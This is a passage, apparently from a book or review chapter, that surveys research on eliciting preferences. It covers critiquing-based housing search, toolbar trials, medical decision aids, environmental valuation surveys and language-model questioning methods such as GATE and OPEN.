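Viappiani, Faltings and Pu (2011), in *Preference-based Search using Example-Critiquing with Suggestions*, illustrate this with a student looking for somewhere to live. Their example has seven homes, of which these four matter most:

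| Home | Rent in Swiss francs | Type | Minutes to university | Furnished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400 | Room | 17 | Yes |
| B | 600 | Apartment | 14 | No |
| C | 600 | Studio | 5 | No |
| D | 800 | Apartment | 7 | No |

The student tells the tool only that she wants a low rent, so it shows her home A. She sees that A is furnished and realises that she wants an unfurnished place. The tool adds this to its model and shows her B. She notices B's 14-minute journey and asks for less than ten minutes, so the tool shows her C, which suits her best. She had all three preferences from the start but mentioned two of them only after seeing homes that didn't meet them.

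The tool has to keep a record of her objections. Some critiquing tools keep no model of the user's preferences and look for a home similar to the current one that resolves the latest complaint. Such a tool would move from B to D when she asked for a shorter journey and back to B when she complained about the rent, and it could repeat this indefinitely without showing her C.

Objections can be partial. Suppose she wants at least 30 square metres but could live with a little less. The tool can count a home of 30 square metres or more as no violation, one of 28 as a violation of 0.4, and one below 25 as a full violation. It then adds up the violations for each home and shows the homes with the lowest totals.

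A direct comparison question could have misled the same student. Suppose the tool had begun by asking "room, studio or apartment?" She had no real preference among these, but she might have answered "apartment" because she knew that apartments tend to be unfurnished. The tool would then have steered her towards B or D and away from C, an unfurnished studio. Viappiani and colleagues use Keeney's term "means objective" for a goal like wanting an apartment in order to get an unfurnished home. Her answer resembles the shoppers' use of quilting to judge how absorbent a paper towel was, except that here the question would have prompted the mistake by asking about the type of home instead of furniture.

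The user study in *Evaluating Preference-Based Search Tools* (Viappiani and colleagues, 2006) compared example critiquing with the more common method of filling in a form. People who used example critiquing were almost three times as accurate at finding the option they most wanted, with only slightly more effort.

### Adding suggestions

Critiquing can also miss preferences, because people can object only to what the examples bring to mind. Viappiani and colleagues describe someone who asks for a cheap laptop with a long battery life. The best matches may all have 14-inch screens and weigh about three kilograms, so she never learns that lighter ones exist and never says that she would like one. The first-time boot buyer had the same problem with fit.

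Their remedy is to show some suggestions beside the best matches. A suggestion is an option that doesn't look best on the preferences a person has stated, but might well become best if she has another preference she hasn't stated. In simulations with nine attributes and nine preferences, suggestions chosen this way uncovered about 70% of the hidden preferences, compared with 4% for suggestions chosen at random and 5% for a set chosen purely for variety. But the simulated users reacted to the suggestions as the theory assumed they would, so the researchers also tested the method on people.

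Researchers put a housing search tool online for students in the winter of 2004–2005 and analysed the records of 63 active users. Those who saw suggestions added an average of 1.46 preferences to their initial ones, compared with 0.64 for those who didn't. Both groups went through about three rounds of revision.

To find out whether this led to better choices, the researchers watched another 40 students search. Each student used two versions of the tool. One showed six best matches, and the other showed three best matches and three suggestions. Afterwards the students read through all 100 listings and said which home they really liked best. A search counted as accurate if it had led them to that home:

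| Order of use | Accuracy of first search | Accuracy of second search |
|---|---|---|
| Without suggestions, then with | 45% | 80% |
| With suggestions, then without | 72% | 67% |

The paper's abstract reports an improvement of up to 78%, which is the relative increase from 45% to 80%. The students made this gain on their second search, but the other group's accuracy didn't improve on its second search, which suggests that the gain didn't come from practice. Ten students in each group changed their choice between searches. In the group that gained suggestions, eight of the ten said the new home was better, while in the group that lost them, six of the ten said it was only as good as the old one.

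Comparing the two first searches avoids the problem of practice. The results were 45% and 72%, a large difference, but not quite large enough to rule out chance with only about 20 students in each group.

Suggestions seem to have worked partly by getting students to state more preferences. Of the students who missed their favourite home on the first try, 83% of those who then stated more preferences found it on the second, compared with 45% of the rest. But the researchers couldn't show that the number of preferences explained the whole improvement, and they think suggestions also led students to state better ones. Of the 40 students, 27 already knew the local housing market, so the benefit wasn't limited to beginners. The study did not report whether newcomers gained more.

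The students also chose homes with about 7% higher rent when they used suggestions. The researchers take this as a sign of satisfaction because, they argue, people pay more only for something they like better. That may be right for a university housing list, but a shop that chose its own suggestions would also welcome the result because it would earn more.

### Using it before judging it

A housing tool can show a student the rent and the journey time, but not what the journey is like in February. People may have to try an option to judge attributes like that. In *Toward Experiential Utility Elicitation for Interface Customization*, Hui and Boutilier (2012) tested whether trying an option changes what people say they want.

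The researchers used a PowerPoint toolbar that predicts how the user wants to highlight a phrase and offers icons that apply the whole style in one click. The toolbar could show one, five or ten icons, and its best icon could save the user four steps, two or none. The researchers also varied the difficulty of the task by using colours and fonts that were either very different or hard to tell apart. They wanted to know how much each person valued each of the 18 resulting combinations.

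They asked people to choose between a toolbar that was always of the same middling quality and one that was sometimes the best possible and sometimes the worst. By changing how often the second toolbar was at its best, they could narrow down the value of the first. For a conceptual question, people looked at screenshots and imagined using both systems. For an experiential question, they carried out ten highlighting tasks with each system and then said which they preferred. Two further groups received a mixture:

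| Method | People | Average time | How people coped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagine both systems | 13 | 30 minutes | The questions were hard to explain, and people sometimes contradicted earlier answers |
| Use both systems | 8 | 2 hours, over two sessions | The questions needed little explanation, but people tired early and needed breaks |
| Training session, then imagine | 9 | 30 minutes | The questions were easier to understand, and people didn't seem tired |
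| Training and five questions answered by use, then imagine | 8 | 60 minutes | As above, and people used their first five answers as a reference for the rest |

People who had used the toolbars tended to value the help more than people who had only imagined it. Hui and Boutilier think the second group didn't appreciate how tedious it is to highlight one phrase after another by hand. But when the fonts were hard to tell apart and the toolbar had ten icons, even a perfect suggestion was less useful than people had imagined, perhaps because they had to find it among nine similar ones.

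The evidence for these differences is weak. The two groups' average values differed significantly when the researchers tested all the combinations together, but 21 people is a small sample for comparing so many values. Only one combination differed significantly by itself, which is about as many as chance would produce.

In the mixed methods, people who had only a training session unexpectedly tended to value the toolbar less than people who had never used it. Hui and Boutilier suggest that the session showed people the nuisance of searching through icons but was too short to show how much work the icons saved. Adding five questions that people answered by using the toolbar brought their values close to those of people who had used it throughout. If these results hold for other products, a brief trial could mislead people more than no trial at all.

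### Effort and expressiveness

*Designing interfaces for explicit preference elicitation* (Pommeranz, Broekens and colleagues, 2012) reports three studies of how much effort people will put into stating their preferences and what they want in return.

In the first, 32 people, mostly students and researchers in information technology, stated their preferences about holidays in eight ways. The holidays varied in location, accommodation and type, with three options for each, making 27 combinations. People disliked ranking all 27 holidays more than any other task and found it took the most effort. They liked ranking or rating one feature at a time, which was easy.

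So far, people liked the easier methods more, but there were two exceptions. In one, people started from a random holiday and changed one feature at a time until they reached their favourite, then did the same to find their least favourite. They rated this as more effort and less intuitive than ranking the features, but still liked it. In the other, people showed how they felt about a holiday by moving the mouse to change a cartoon face's expression. This took more effort than an ordinary rating scale, but people liked it just as much.

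Changing one feature at a time also showed that 34% of people had a best and a worst holiday with at least one feature in common, which the easier questions had missed. Someone might love camping by the Mediterranean and hate it in Scandinavia, and ranking "camping" by itself could not show that. Such a preference would also break the independence that the additive model requires. But some of these people may not have cared about the shared feature.

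Pommeranz and colleagues suspected that people would work harder if they could express more. In their second study, 41 people rated 30 songs and 30 pictures of famous people as thumbs-up, thumbs-down or neutral. They could stop there or go on to add a star rating, then a facial expression, then a comment. On average, they used 2.1 of the four levels for familiar items and 1.7 for unfamiliar ones. They gave more detail when their opinion was positive or negative than when it was neutral. The researchers advise against asking for details after a neutral answer, which they expect would annoy people.

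The third study looked at decisions with more at stake. Eight people tried four experimental programs for stating job preferences, including a chat with a virtual agent that a hidden human operated, and then designed their own programs in two groups. They most valued seeing how a change in their stated preferences affected which jobs ranked highest. Both groups designed a screen that showed a person's broad interests, specific preferences and matching job offers. Participants had trouble fitting into ready-made profiles such as "family-oriented" or "career-oriented". Because they answered on behalf of an imaginary 35-year-old father, the study shows what they found helpful in a program, but not whether it helped them find a job they wanted.

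### Help with unfamiliar choices

Those three studies predate chatbots that can answer almost any question about a product. In *ChoiceMates*, Park, Song and colleagues (2023) built such a tool for people who have to choose in a field they don't know.

They first interviewed 14 people and watched them research an unfamiliar choice, such as a robot vacuum cleaner or a child's car seat. People who browsed shopping sites didn't know enough about the product to compare the options, so they left to read reviews or summaries. Twelve of the 14 said they had previously asked someone with expertise, who could explain the basics and ask about their situation. One participant choosing a café to cater an event struggled to rank the criteria, and realised only at the end that catering experience was the one that mattered.

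When a user asks for, say, a camera, ChoiceMates creates three to six characters. Each has an occupation or hobby, has "chosen" one camera, and explains why. One might be a travel blogger who wanted something compact, and another a professional who wanted the best picture. The user can question them, ask them to debate, and save the criteria and cameras that interest her. She therefore sees options and explanations before she has to say what she wants. The researchers built the tool around options partly because earlier work had found that novices preferred them to lists of attributes.

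Twelve people tested the tool on climbing shoes, fabric shavers and robot vacuum cleaners, picked because they knew little about them. Each person made one choice with ChoiceMates, one with ordinary web search, which could include ChatGPT, and one with an existing chatbot that sets several agents to work on the user's request. They had up to 20 minutes for each. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated the two chatbots and the web like this:

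| | Web search | Existing chatbot | ChoiceMates |
|---|---|---|---|
| It helped me understand my own situation | 4.3 | 5.6 | 6.3 |
| I was satisfied with the process | 4.1 | 5.6 | 5.6 |
| My final decision was good | 5.1 | 4.7 | 6.3 |

People were as satisfied with the existing chatbot as with ChoiceMates, but thought they had made a worse decision with the chatbot. One participant described answering its questions, receiving some options and taking the one it recommended. Another ended up with "a product that I am not likely to buy". Participants found the chatbot's questions useful, including one about budget. But it did little to encourage them to explore, and they sent it fewer messages than they sent ChoiceMates.

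One participant learned from ChoiceMates that portability mattered, because a character kept bringing it up. The character may have filled a gap in her knowledge, as when someone tells the boot buyer about fit, or it may have persuaded her by repetition. We can't tell which from the study. The characters also had never used the products they recommended, so when one participant asked a character how long it had owned its fabric shaver, it could only make up an answer.

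The study had no expert group, so it can't show whether people who know about vacuum cleaners would find the characters useful or tiresome. The tool also used a June 2023 version of GPT-4, and a current model would probably explain the products better.

### What counts as the right choice

Park, Song and colleagues relied on people's own judgement of their decisions, as did Pommeranz and colleagues for most of their results. This is a reasonable way to find out whether people enjoy using a tool and would use it again, but a poor way to find out whether a novice chose well, for the same reason that satisfaction is a weak measure.

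The housing study used a better test because it compared the students' choices with the ones they made after reading every listing. If a student changes her mind after reading 100 listings, the tool must have missed something she can recognise herself, without an expert deciding what is good for her.

But the later choice may not be her true preference, because she had just used the tool twice and it may have influenced what she cared about. The job-offer experiments suggest that she might also have come to like a home's features more because she had already picked it. And she was still choosing from descriptions, so someone who misjudged a half-hour commute while using the tool could misjudge it again while reading the list. The test shows how well a quick search predicts a careful one. To find out how well either predicts what students think of a home after living there, the researchers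 would have had to go back to them in the spring.

Even that might not settle it, since a year in a noisy flat can teach someone to value quiet. Hui and Boutilier accept a similar limit on their own work, saying that they believe answers based on use are closer to people's true preferences but that their experiment can't establish this. It shows that people give different answers when they use a toolbar than when they imagine using it. The argument for trusting the answers based on use has to rest on those people having known what they were judging.

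### Do novices want to learn?

A shop owner might object that customers like easy questions and don't come in to learn about fabrics, and there is good evidence for this objection. People in the holiday study liked the tasks that demanded the least effort, and Schnabel and colleagues note that users often skip the questionnaires that services show to new members. Pommeranz and colleagues cite an experiment by Aloysius and colleagues in which people were less willing to accept a decision tool that made them compare attributes directly than one that let them rate each attribute separately. The comparisons felt like more work and left people more conflicted, so they thought the tool was less accurate, regardless of its actual accuracy.

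That last result is awkward for the owner, though, because it counts against making people face trade-offs. "Viscose or lyocell?" is easy only for customers who don't try to work out the answer, and it makes everyone else face a trade-off.

Better questions also don't have to be harder to answer. The needs-based computer system gave novices better results without teaching them what memory does. Students who saw suggested homes chose in about four rounds, compared with about six for those who didn't. Schnabel and colleagues report that their own short questionnaire, based on how people explain their likes, produced more accurate recommendations than several standard methods for the same effort or less.

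Some customers will still want to click a button and leave, which is sensible for a £25 shirt. The shop can choose a fabric for them or let them click "either". It doesn't have to teach them anything, as long as it doesn't store a guess as a preference.

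## Medical decision aids and public valuation surveys

Some medical choices are harder to hand over to someone else than the choice of a shirt, because the right option depends on what the patient cares about and she has to live with the result. Doctors have long tried to explain such choices before asking patients to make them, and they have tested their methods in large trials. Economists who ask the public to value forests and lakes face a similar problem, because few respondents have ever bought anything like them.

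### A choice about childbirth

A pregnant woman whose last baby was born by caesarean can often choose between planning a vaginal birth and booking another caesarean. A midwife who asks which she would prefer is asking a direct comparison question. A patient decision aid, such as a booklet, video or website, prepares her for that question. According to *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions* (2024), a review published by the medical research organisation Cochrane, an aid at a minimum makes the decision explicit, gives evidence about the benefits and harms of the options, and helps people clarify how they value the options' features.

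For the evidence, an aid could use figures like these, from guidance that Britain's Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists published in 2015:

| | Planned vaginal birth | Planned caesarean |
|---|---|---|
| Type of birth | Vaginal for 72 to 75 women in 100, an unplanned caesarean for the rest | Caesarean |
| Tearing of the womb, usually at the old scar | About 1 in 200 | Much less likely |
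| Short-term breathing problems for the baby | 2 to 3 in 100 | 4 to 5 in 100 |
| Later pregnancies | Fewer complications if the birth is vaginal | Higher risk of problems with the placenta |

The table shows her which attributes differ and how each option scores. It doesn't show her what recovering from an operation is like with a toddler in the house, although she may remember some of that from last time. It also doesn't show her whether a 1 in 200 chance of a tear is worth accepting for a good chance of avoiding surgery. If she is like Ben with his two shirts, she could learn every figure and still be unable to choose.

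### What the trials found

The 2024 Cochrane review of decision aids covers 209 trials, with 107,698 participants and 71 different decisions (Jenkins, *Benefits of using decision aids highlighted in updated Cochrane review*). Researchers compared people who received an aid with people who received usual care, which could mean general information or nothing.

*The Meaning of Screening*, a study of an educational game about prenatal tests, summarises a review of decision aids. People given an aid scored 12 points higher on a 100-point knowledge scale and were nearly twice as likely to judge the risks accurately. When the aid included an exercise to clarify values, they were also more likely to make choices that fitted their values. The reviewers found no evidence that aids increased anxiety or regret. On a ten-question test, though, a gain of 12 points is only about one more correct answer,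 so many people presumably still misunderstood something.

Decision aids have a less consistent effect on which option people choose. *Decision Aids for Prostate Cancer Screening Choice*, a review, found a possible gain in knowledge but no apparent effect on whether men had the screening test. By contrast, in a trial of 742 pregnant women who had previously had a caesarean, those who used an aid that calculated which option suited their values had more vaginal births.

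A decision aid can change many people's choices without changing how many people choose each option. If ten women switch from vaginal birth to caesarean and another ten switch the other way, the hospital's totals stay the same. In a trial with 199 men, an exercise that had them compare their options on set criteria reduced prostate screening overall, but screening rose among African American men and fell among white men. The share of people choosing each option is therefore a poor measure of whether an aid helped them. Researchers would rather know whether each person's choice fits that person's values.

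### Helping people decide what matters

Values clarification is the process of sorting out what matters to a person in a particular health decision. A decision aid can support this implicitly by describing the options vividly and encouraging her to think about them. Explicit values clarification requires an activity, such as filling in a worksheet or discussing her priorities with someone. She might list pros and cons, divide a fixed number of points among the options' attributes, or say how many years of life she would give up to avoid a disability.

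*Clarifying Values* (Witteman, Ndjaboue and colleagues, 2021) reviewed randomised trials of 43 explicit methods. In the 11 trials that counted choices at odds with people's stated values, the methods reduced such choices by about four per hundred people. In 14 trials, they also slightly reduced decisional conflict, a measure of how unsure, uninformed or unsupported people feel about a decision.

One of the trials, which involved 894 women choosing a treatment for heavy periods, suggests why facts alone may not be enough. Information by itself didn't affect what they chose, but women who also discussed what mattered to them had fewer invasive treatments and were more satisfied. We would expect this if many of the women resembled Ben more than Anna.

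*Patient values in patient-provider communication* describes how consultations about joining early trials of cancer drugs changed after a clinic introduced an online tool for clarifying patients' values. Before the tool, patients mostly hinted at their values by asking about side effects, and oncologists tended to respond with more facts about the trial. Afterwards, doctors and patients more often discussed what the patient wanted from treatment.

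Witteman and colleagues did not find that methods that made people say what they would give up worked better than methods that didn't. With only 11 trials to compare, they could easily have missed a difference, but these trials provide no good evidence that patients must explicitly consider a trade-off to choose well.

People can also feel clear about a decision without choosing in line with their values. In several large online experiments, people imagined that they had colon cancer and chose between two operations. Listing pros and cons or rating the importance of each outcome reduced their decisional conflict, but didn't make their choices fit their values any better. Methods that calculated which operation fitted their ratings did improve the fit, but all of these methods would have looked helpful if judged only by how confident people felt.

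### Does a matching choice show a good one?

To judge whether a choice matches someone's values, researchers running a trial need a record of those values. Suppose the pregnant woman rates avoiding surgery as 9 out of 10 and avoiding a tear as 4. A researcher could then count a planned vaginal birth as a match and a planned caesarean as a mismatch. The result is only as reliable as the ratings, which have the same weakness as the importance ratings in the boot shop.

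*Recognizing difficult trade-offs* surveyed about 800 family practice patients about end-of-life care. Patients rated the importance of living as long as possible, and of being comfortable and suffering as little as possible. The median rating for each was 10 out of 10. The patients may well have been sincere, since most people want both, but a doctor can't tell from these ratings whether to offer a painful treatment that adds two months of life. If a patient rated both goals 10, a researcher also couldn't use her ratings to check whether her choice fit her values, because almost any treatment would fit one of the two goals.

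Some aids make this worse with badly written questions. *Patient decision aids*, an analysis of what aids contain, criticises one that asks cancer patients how important this statement is to them: "I want chemo or lymph node surgery for the best chance of cure". A patient who can have surgery but not chemotherapy has no clear way to answer. The statement also names the treatments, so agreeing with it is nearly the same as choosing one.

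*Development of a patient decision aid* describes an aid for people with a common skin cancer. Its designers first tried statements such as "I want to avoid surgery", but patients struggled to connect them with treatments. The designers replaced the statements with short accounts of imaginary patients who had different reasons for their choices. Looking for someone like themselves is easier for patients, but it gives whoever writes the stories some power to steer the choice.

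Clarification exercises can also change the values they are supposed to measure. In a trial on prostate screening, men who completed a series of choices between described options became slightly less likely to name dying as the most important consideration. Men who rated and ranked the same kind of considerations gave dying more importance. Neither exercise changed how many men intended to have the test. A researcher checking whether men's intentions matched their values could therefore reach different conclusions depending on which exercise the men had done.

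The timing of the measurement also matters. Simon and colleagues found with job offers that people's ratings of features can shift to favour the option they are about to choose. A trial that records values at the end may therefore find a match between values and choice that patients created while deciding. A trial that records values at the beginning may count learning as a mismatch, as when a woman first hears about the risk of a tear from the aid, decides that it worries her and books a caesarean.

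Witteman and colleagues acknowledge that experts disagree about how to measure what matters to people, and about whether it can be measured at all. Their strongest result was that methods based on multi-criteria decision analysis, in which a model like the one for boots scores each option using the person's answers, did best at producing matches. But they point out that these methods show people which option matches their answers, so a patient who followed the recommendation without thinking would get a perfect score.

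A match between patients' stated values and their choices also doesn't show that they understood the choice, since some of the trials didn't measure knowledge. The boot buyer's choice matched her stated values too, though she had never heard of fit. A better test would require both adequate knowledge and a match, and would follow people up later. Regret is therefore worth measuring, and in one trial values clarification reduced it only after a year. But regret is an imperfect measure, because a woman may regret a sensible decision after a difficult birth.

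### Surveys about things nobody buys

Governments often need to know how much people value clean water, wildlife or lower health risks. Johnston and colleagues, in *Contemporary Guidance for Stated Preference Studies*, point out that surveys are the only way to estimate the value people place on something they don't use, such as a forest they will never visit, because no purchase or journey would reveal it.

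Many of these surveys use a discrete choice experiment, in which respondents make a series of choices between options described by their attributes. A question about a polluted lake might offer one plan that halves the number of dead fish on the beaches and costs each household $20 a year, and another that removes nearly all of them for $60. Later questions change the amounts. An analyst then estimates how much weight respondents give each attribute, using a model of choice with random error like the one described earlier. If cost is one of the attributes, the analyst can also use the weights to calculate how much people would pay for a given improvement.

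This is much better than asking "the cheap plan or the thorough plan?", because respondents can see the size of each difference. They may still misread the question or stop paying attention, so analysts add several checks:

| Check | What happens | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Warm-up task | Respondents practise on an easy question, with an explanation of the attributes | They may learn the format without learning what the attributes mean |
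| Dominant option | One plan is at least as good in every respect and better in some | Someone who ignores an important attribute can still pass |
| Repeated question | The same choice appears again later | A person can repeat the same mistake |
| Interview with thinking aloud | A few people say what they are thinking as they answer | The rest of the sample may think differently |

The question with a dominant option is good for catching people who aren't reading, but someone clicking at random between two plans has an even chance of passing, and the test involves no trade-off. The repeated question can be too strict. People contradict themselves most often on hard trade-offs, as Shubatt and Yang found with phone plans, so dropping everyone who answers inconsistently may exclude people who took the choice seriously.

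Interviews are slower but can reveal mistakes that no pattern of answers would. A respondent whose survey answer suggests a strong preference for fewer dead fish might explain in an interview that she rejected the $20 plan because she thought anything so cheap must be a trick.

Respondents can also change their minds as they go. By the tenth question, a respondent has seen nine pairs and may have learned that $20 is low compared with the other prices in the survey.

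Two of the trials that Witteman and colleagues reviewed used discrete choice experiments to help people think about bowel cancer screening, one with 104 people and the other with 615. Making the choices affected which feature of a test people called most important. It didn't affect how clear they felt about their values, whether they intended to have screening, or which test they preferred when the tests were unnamed. So the experiments seem to have changed what people said about their priorities more than their decision.

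An analyst can look for learning by estimating the weights separately from early and late answers. If the weights differ, the late answers aren't necessarily better. People may have worked out what they want, or they may have got tired and started choosing the cheapest plan every time.

### When to expect an answer

All these checks assume that respondents have something worth measuring. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff questioned this in a 1991 paper, *Value Elicitation: Is There Anything in There?* At one extreme, researchers assume that people have an articulated value, meaning one they have already worked out, for almost anything a survey might ask about. At the other, people have only a few basic values and must work out what these imply for each new question. Fischhoff listed conditions that make an articulated value more likely. Several of them separate a regular's coffee order from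 a question about pollution in Lake Michigan:

| Condition | Coffee order | Pollution in the lake |
|---|---|---|
| The person knows the topic at first hand | Yes | Mostly people who live nearby |
| She has heard others discuss it | Hardly necessary | Perhaps, if it was in the news |
| It has few consequences, and they are alike | Yes | No, they include dead fish, lost jobs and spoiled views |
| She has experienced the consequences | Yes | Seldom |
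| The consequences are certain | Nearly | No |
| She answers in a single role | Yes | No, she may be a taxpayer, a parent and an angler |
| The question has a familiar form | Yes | No, few people have ever put a price on a lake |

The conditions can be met to different degrees, and meeting them doesn't guarantee anything. Someone can have a firm view about an unfamiliar topic, and can be sure that selling something is wrong without having any rate at which she would trade it. *What's bad is easy* reports that people consistently disapproved of taboo items across several question formats, even when they had to answer with an amount of money. The researchers concluded that such answers are better understood as attitudes than as economic valuations.

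A 1979 study that Slovic and colleagues describe shows that people lack a set rate for converting deaths into dollars. Two groups compared the seriousness of deaths from 34 causes with a standard loss to society, which was $1 million for the first group and $10,000 for the second. On average, the first group judged a death caused by alcohol to be 0.91 times as serious as its standard, and the second group 0.89 times. Taken literally, these judgments value the death at $910,000 and $8,900. Yet the two groups agreed closely about which causes were worse, so they seem to have had real views about how serious the deaths were relative to each other, but not about their dollar value.

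### Building a value in steps

Slovic and colleagues applied results like this to contingent valuation, in which a survey describes a change to something like a lake and asks people how much they would pay for it. They concluded that if people have to construct the amount while answering, researchers should help them do it carefully. They proposed an approach based on the additive model and illustrated it with an imaginary pollution spill in Lake Michigan.

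The analyst begins by asking scientists what the spill did and members of the public why they care. The death of many fish might matter because of the sight and smell of them on the shore, the loss of genetic diversity, or the loss of fishing jobs. The analyst convenes three to ten groups of three to seven people. The members of each group share an interest, such as environmental campaigners or the local chamber of commerce. Together, the analyst and the groups build a list of attributes that everyone accepts as complete, with a concrete measure for each, such as the number of dead fish per acre of beach.

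Next, the groups score the possible outcomes on each measure from 0 to 100 and decide how much each range matters compared with the others, much as in swing weighting. The analyst checks that their answers are consistent. If a group says that the full range on beaches matters twice as much as the range on jobs, and jobs four times as much as tourism, then beaches should matter eight times as much as tourism. If the group gives a different ratio, it has to reconsider at least one of its answers.

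The analyst then adds up the harm and converts it to money. Suppose that losing a ton of fish costs one fishery $4,000 and counts as 2 points of harm. Each point is then worth $2,000, so a spill that causes 500 points of harm does $1 million in damage. An error in the price of the fish would carry through to the total, so the researchers recommend using several harms with known point and dollar values.

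Finally, the analyst varies the scores and weights to see which ones affect the total most. If campaigners arrive at $3 million and the chamber of commerce at $1 million, this can show which disagreement causes the gap. The analyst may then ask whether each group could accept small changes to bring the totals closer. This is useful in a negotiation, but groups that compromise because an analyst asked them to haven't necessarily discovered what they value.

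A patient decision aid tries to teach the patient the facts, but Slovic and colleagues doubt that most people can become experts on a complicated environmental problem. They therefore leave predictions about fish to scientists and ask the public only how much the outcomes matter. The needs-based computer shop divided the work in the same way.

It also avoids asking people to pay for damage that someone else caused. In one study of air quality, 35% of respondents refused to name a price or said zero, although they reported elsewhere that they cared strongly about cleaner air. Some may have felt that the polluter should pay. The groups in the Lake Michigan example only have to say how bad the damage is.

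When Slovic and colleagues wrote, they knew of no one who had used the method for this purpose. They accepted that it would influence the values it measured, as every method does, but its advantage is that the analyst records each step, so a critic can see which attributes people considered. Members of the public had already used a related approach. In *Eliciting Public Values for Complex Policy Decisions*, Keeney, von Winterfeldt and Eppel describe two forums in which selected West Germans worked through their values on long-term energy policy, partly to test whether people without technical training could do it.

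Payne, Bettman and Schkade (1999), in *Measuring Constructed Preferences*, proposed a "building code" for measuring preferences. A building code rules out ways of building that tend to fail, without saying what a house should look like. They identify faults that can arise while people construct a preference and offer guidelines to reduce them. On this view, an asker should judge an answer partly by how the person reached it. The right guidelines depend on whether the asker wants to design something or predict what people will do.

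### Predicting people who never got the explanation

That distinction helps address a serious objection to teaching people about an issue before surveying them. Suppose a state plans to hold a vote on a tax to clean up the lake. Researchers spend two days explaining the issue to a few dozen people and then ask how they would vote. By then, these people know far more than the average voter, so their answers may be a bad forecast of the result.

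Slovic and colleagues rightly say that a study meant to predict a vote should include anything that will affect how people vote. For example, voters may care whether the pollution came from nature or from a chemical company they detest. But a survey meant to help an American court decide how much a polluter owes for the damage should leave out blame, because the law treats it as irrelevant to the amount.

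However, a forecast based on uninformed answers may become inaccurate as people learn more. An uninformed preference for quilted paper towels might predict a first purchase quite well, but not a second one after the towel failed to soak up spilled milk. Voters can also learn during a campaign, and researchers can't predict from a survey how much they will learn.

A doctor helping an individual patient choose has even less reason to predict what the patient would have chosen without the facts, because that prediction would be of little use to either of them.

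Careful thought doesn't always change people's answers. *Intuitive vs Deliberative Approaches to Making Decisions About Life Support* reports a randomised trial with seriously ill hospital patients. Patients encouraged to deliberate expressed much the same preferences about life support in four situations as those who had to answer intuitively. They may already have known what they wanted, or deliberation may not have helped them work it out. Because the trial compared two ways of thinking, it is weaker evidence about how new facts would affect preferences.

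The objection also applies to sample size. A conventional survey might question a random sample of hundreds or thousands of people, while the Lake Michigan method would involve fewer than a hundred, chosen for their different interests. Those groups may cover the range of opinion without showing how common each opinion is. But Gregory argues that officials who give hundreds or thousands of people ten or fifteen minutes each to speak implicitly ask them to be superficial, and end up with long lists of concerns that nobody has sorted by importance.

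Slovic and colleagues suggest using small groups to identify the attributes and find out which weights affect the result most, then asking the public about those weights in a large survey. An analyst who needs both a forecast and advice could also question a random sample before and after explaining the trade-offs. If 70% support the clean-up tax beforehand and 45% afterwards, the state would probably win a vote held tomorrow, but it should expect complaints once people understand the trade-offs.

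## People answering questions from language models

An analyst needs days to explain a polluted lake to a few dozen people. A language model can question thousands of people separately, adapt each question to the last answer, and explain an unfamiliar word to anyone who asks. This seems well suited to helping people who don't understand the trade-offs they are asked about, but most experiments so far have only measured how well a model can predict people's answers after questioning them. A model can predict those answers accurately even when they are misinformed.

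### Letting the model write the questions

Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, tested a method called GATE (generative active task elicitation), in which a language model writes questions one at a time to find out what someone wants. The researchers recruited 388 people for three tasks. Some said which online articles they would read, some said when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread, and some judged whether strings of text looked like valid email addresses. GPT-4 questioned people for five minutes in one of three ways:

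| Kind of question | Example |
|---|---|
| Open question | What do you enjoy doing in your free time, and why? |
| Yes-or-no question | Do you enjoy reading articles about health and wellness? |
| Generated example | Would you read this article about fusion cooking? |

In the comparison groups, people wrote a paragraph describing their preferences or, for articles only, rated real news stories.

Everyone then judged a test set of 16 articles, 28 moral situations or 54 email addresses. GPT-4 used each person's earlier answers to estimate how likely they were to say yes to each case. If it estimated 80%, it scored 0.8 when the person said yes and 0.2 when they said no. The researchers measured how much the questioning raised this score, and gave more credit for raising it early.

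By this measure, open questions did better than the comparison methods for articles and email addresses, and about as well as a written paragraph for the moral situations. The scores at the end of the five minutes differed less clearly, so part of the advantage was speed. When GPT-4o made the predictions from the same conversations, open questions still did better for articles but did worse for email addresses. People found the questioning no more mentally demanding than writing a paragraph, and they generally found yes-or-no questions and examples easier.

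The people who wrote paragraphs overestimated how much they had covered. Those describing their taste in articles rated their coverage at 5.3 out of 7, but lowered this to 3.9 after seeing the test articles. One person wrote that an email address should end in ".com" or "co.uk", then accepted one ending in ".edu".

GATE's success doesn't show that it would help someone choose between fabrics. People already know what it's like to read about tennis, and the test showed them a description of each article. Email addresses have official rules, but the model scored well by predicting what a person believed about them, even if the belief was wrong. The chatbot couldn't reply to follow-up questions, so the researchers told participants not to ask any, and someone choosing between fabrics couldn't have asked it what lyocell was.

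Li and colleagues checked whether the questioning had changed people's views. For each test case, about the same share of people said yes after GPT-4 had questioned them as after they had written a paragraph. This is reassuring, but changes in opposite directions would cancel out, as with the women choosing how to give birth.

Some models also asked poor questions. When the researchers tried an open-weight model called Mixtral, one person mentioned liking post-apocalyptic fiction, and the model kept asking about it. After more than ten questions, the person asked to talk about running instead, and Mixtral asked whether they had read any articles about how running could help in an emergency.

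### Choosing the most informative pair

The answer to an open question is hard to turn into weights for the additive model, while the answer to a comparison fits it easily. Handa, Gal and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models*, built a news recommender called OPEN around comparisons. Its models are now old, but it shows clearly what such a system assumes. It works in six steps:

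1. GPT-4 lists ten topics that might affect what people read, such as politics, science and food, and ranks them by likely importance.
2. The system creates a large set of imaginary readers and gives each one a random weight for every topic. The weights vary more for topics near the top of the list.
3. It considers pairs of options, each of which is an article on two of the ten topics, and picks the pair whose answer should tell it the most.
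4. GPT-4 turns the pair into a question of the form "Would you prefer option A or option B?", with a sample headline and a one-sentence description for each.
5. The system gives more influence to imaginary readers who would probably have given the same answer, and generates a new set of readers who resemble them.
6. It uses these readers to predict which of two real articles the person would choose.

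For step 3, there are 45 ways to pick two topics out of ten, which gives 990 pairs of different options. The best question divides the imaginary readers sharply. If half of them are 95% likely to choose A and the other half are 95% likely to choose B, the answer is strong evidence of which half the real person resembles. If nearly all of them would choose A, the answer "A" provides very little information. An answer also provides no information if every imaginary reader is 50% likely to choose each option, because either answer fits all of them equally well.

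Step 5 uses the Bradley–Terry model of random error. One imaginary reader might value A at 1.5 more than B, and another might value it at 1.5 less. If the real person picks A, the system raises the first reader's influence relative to the second's by a factor of about 4.5.

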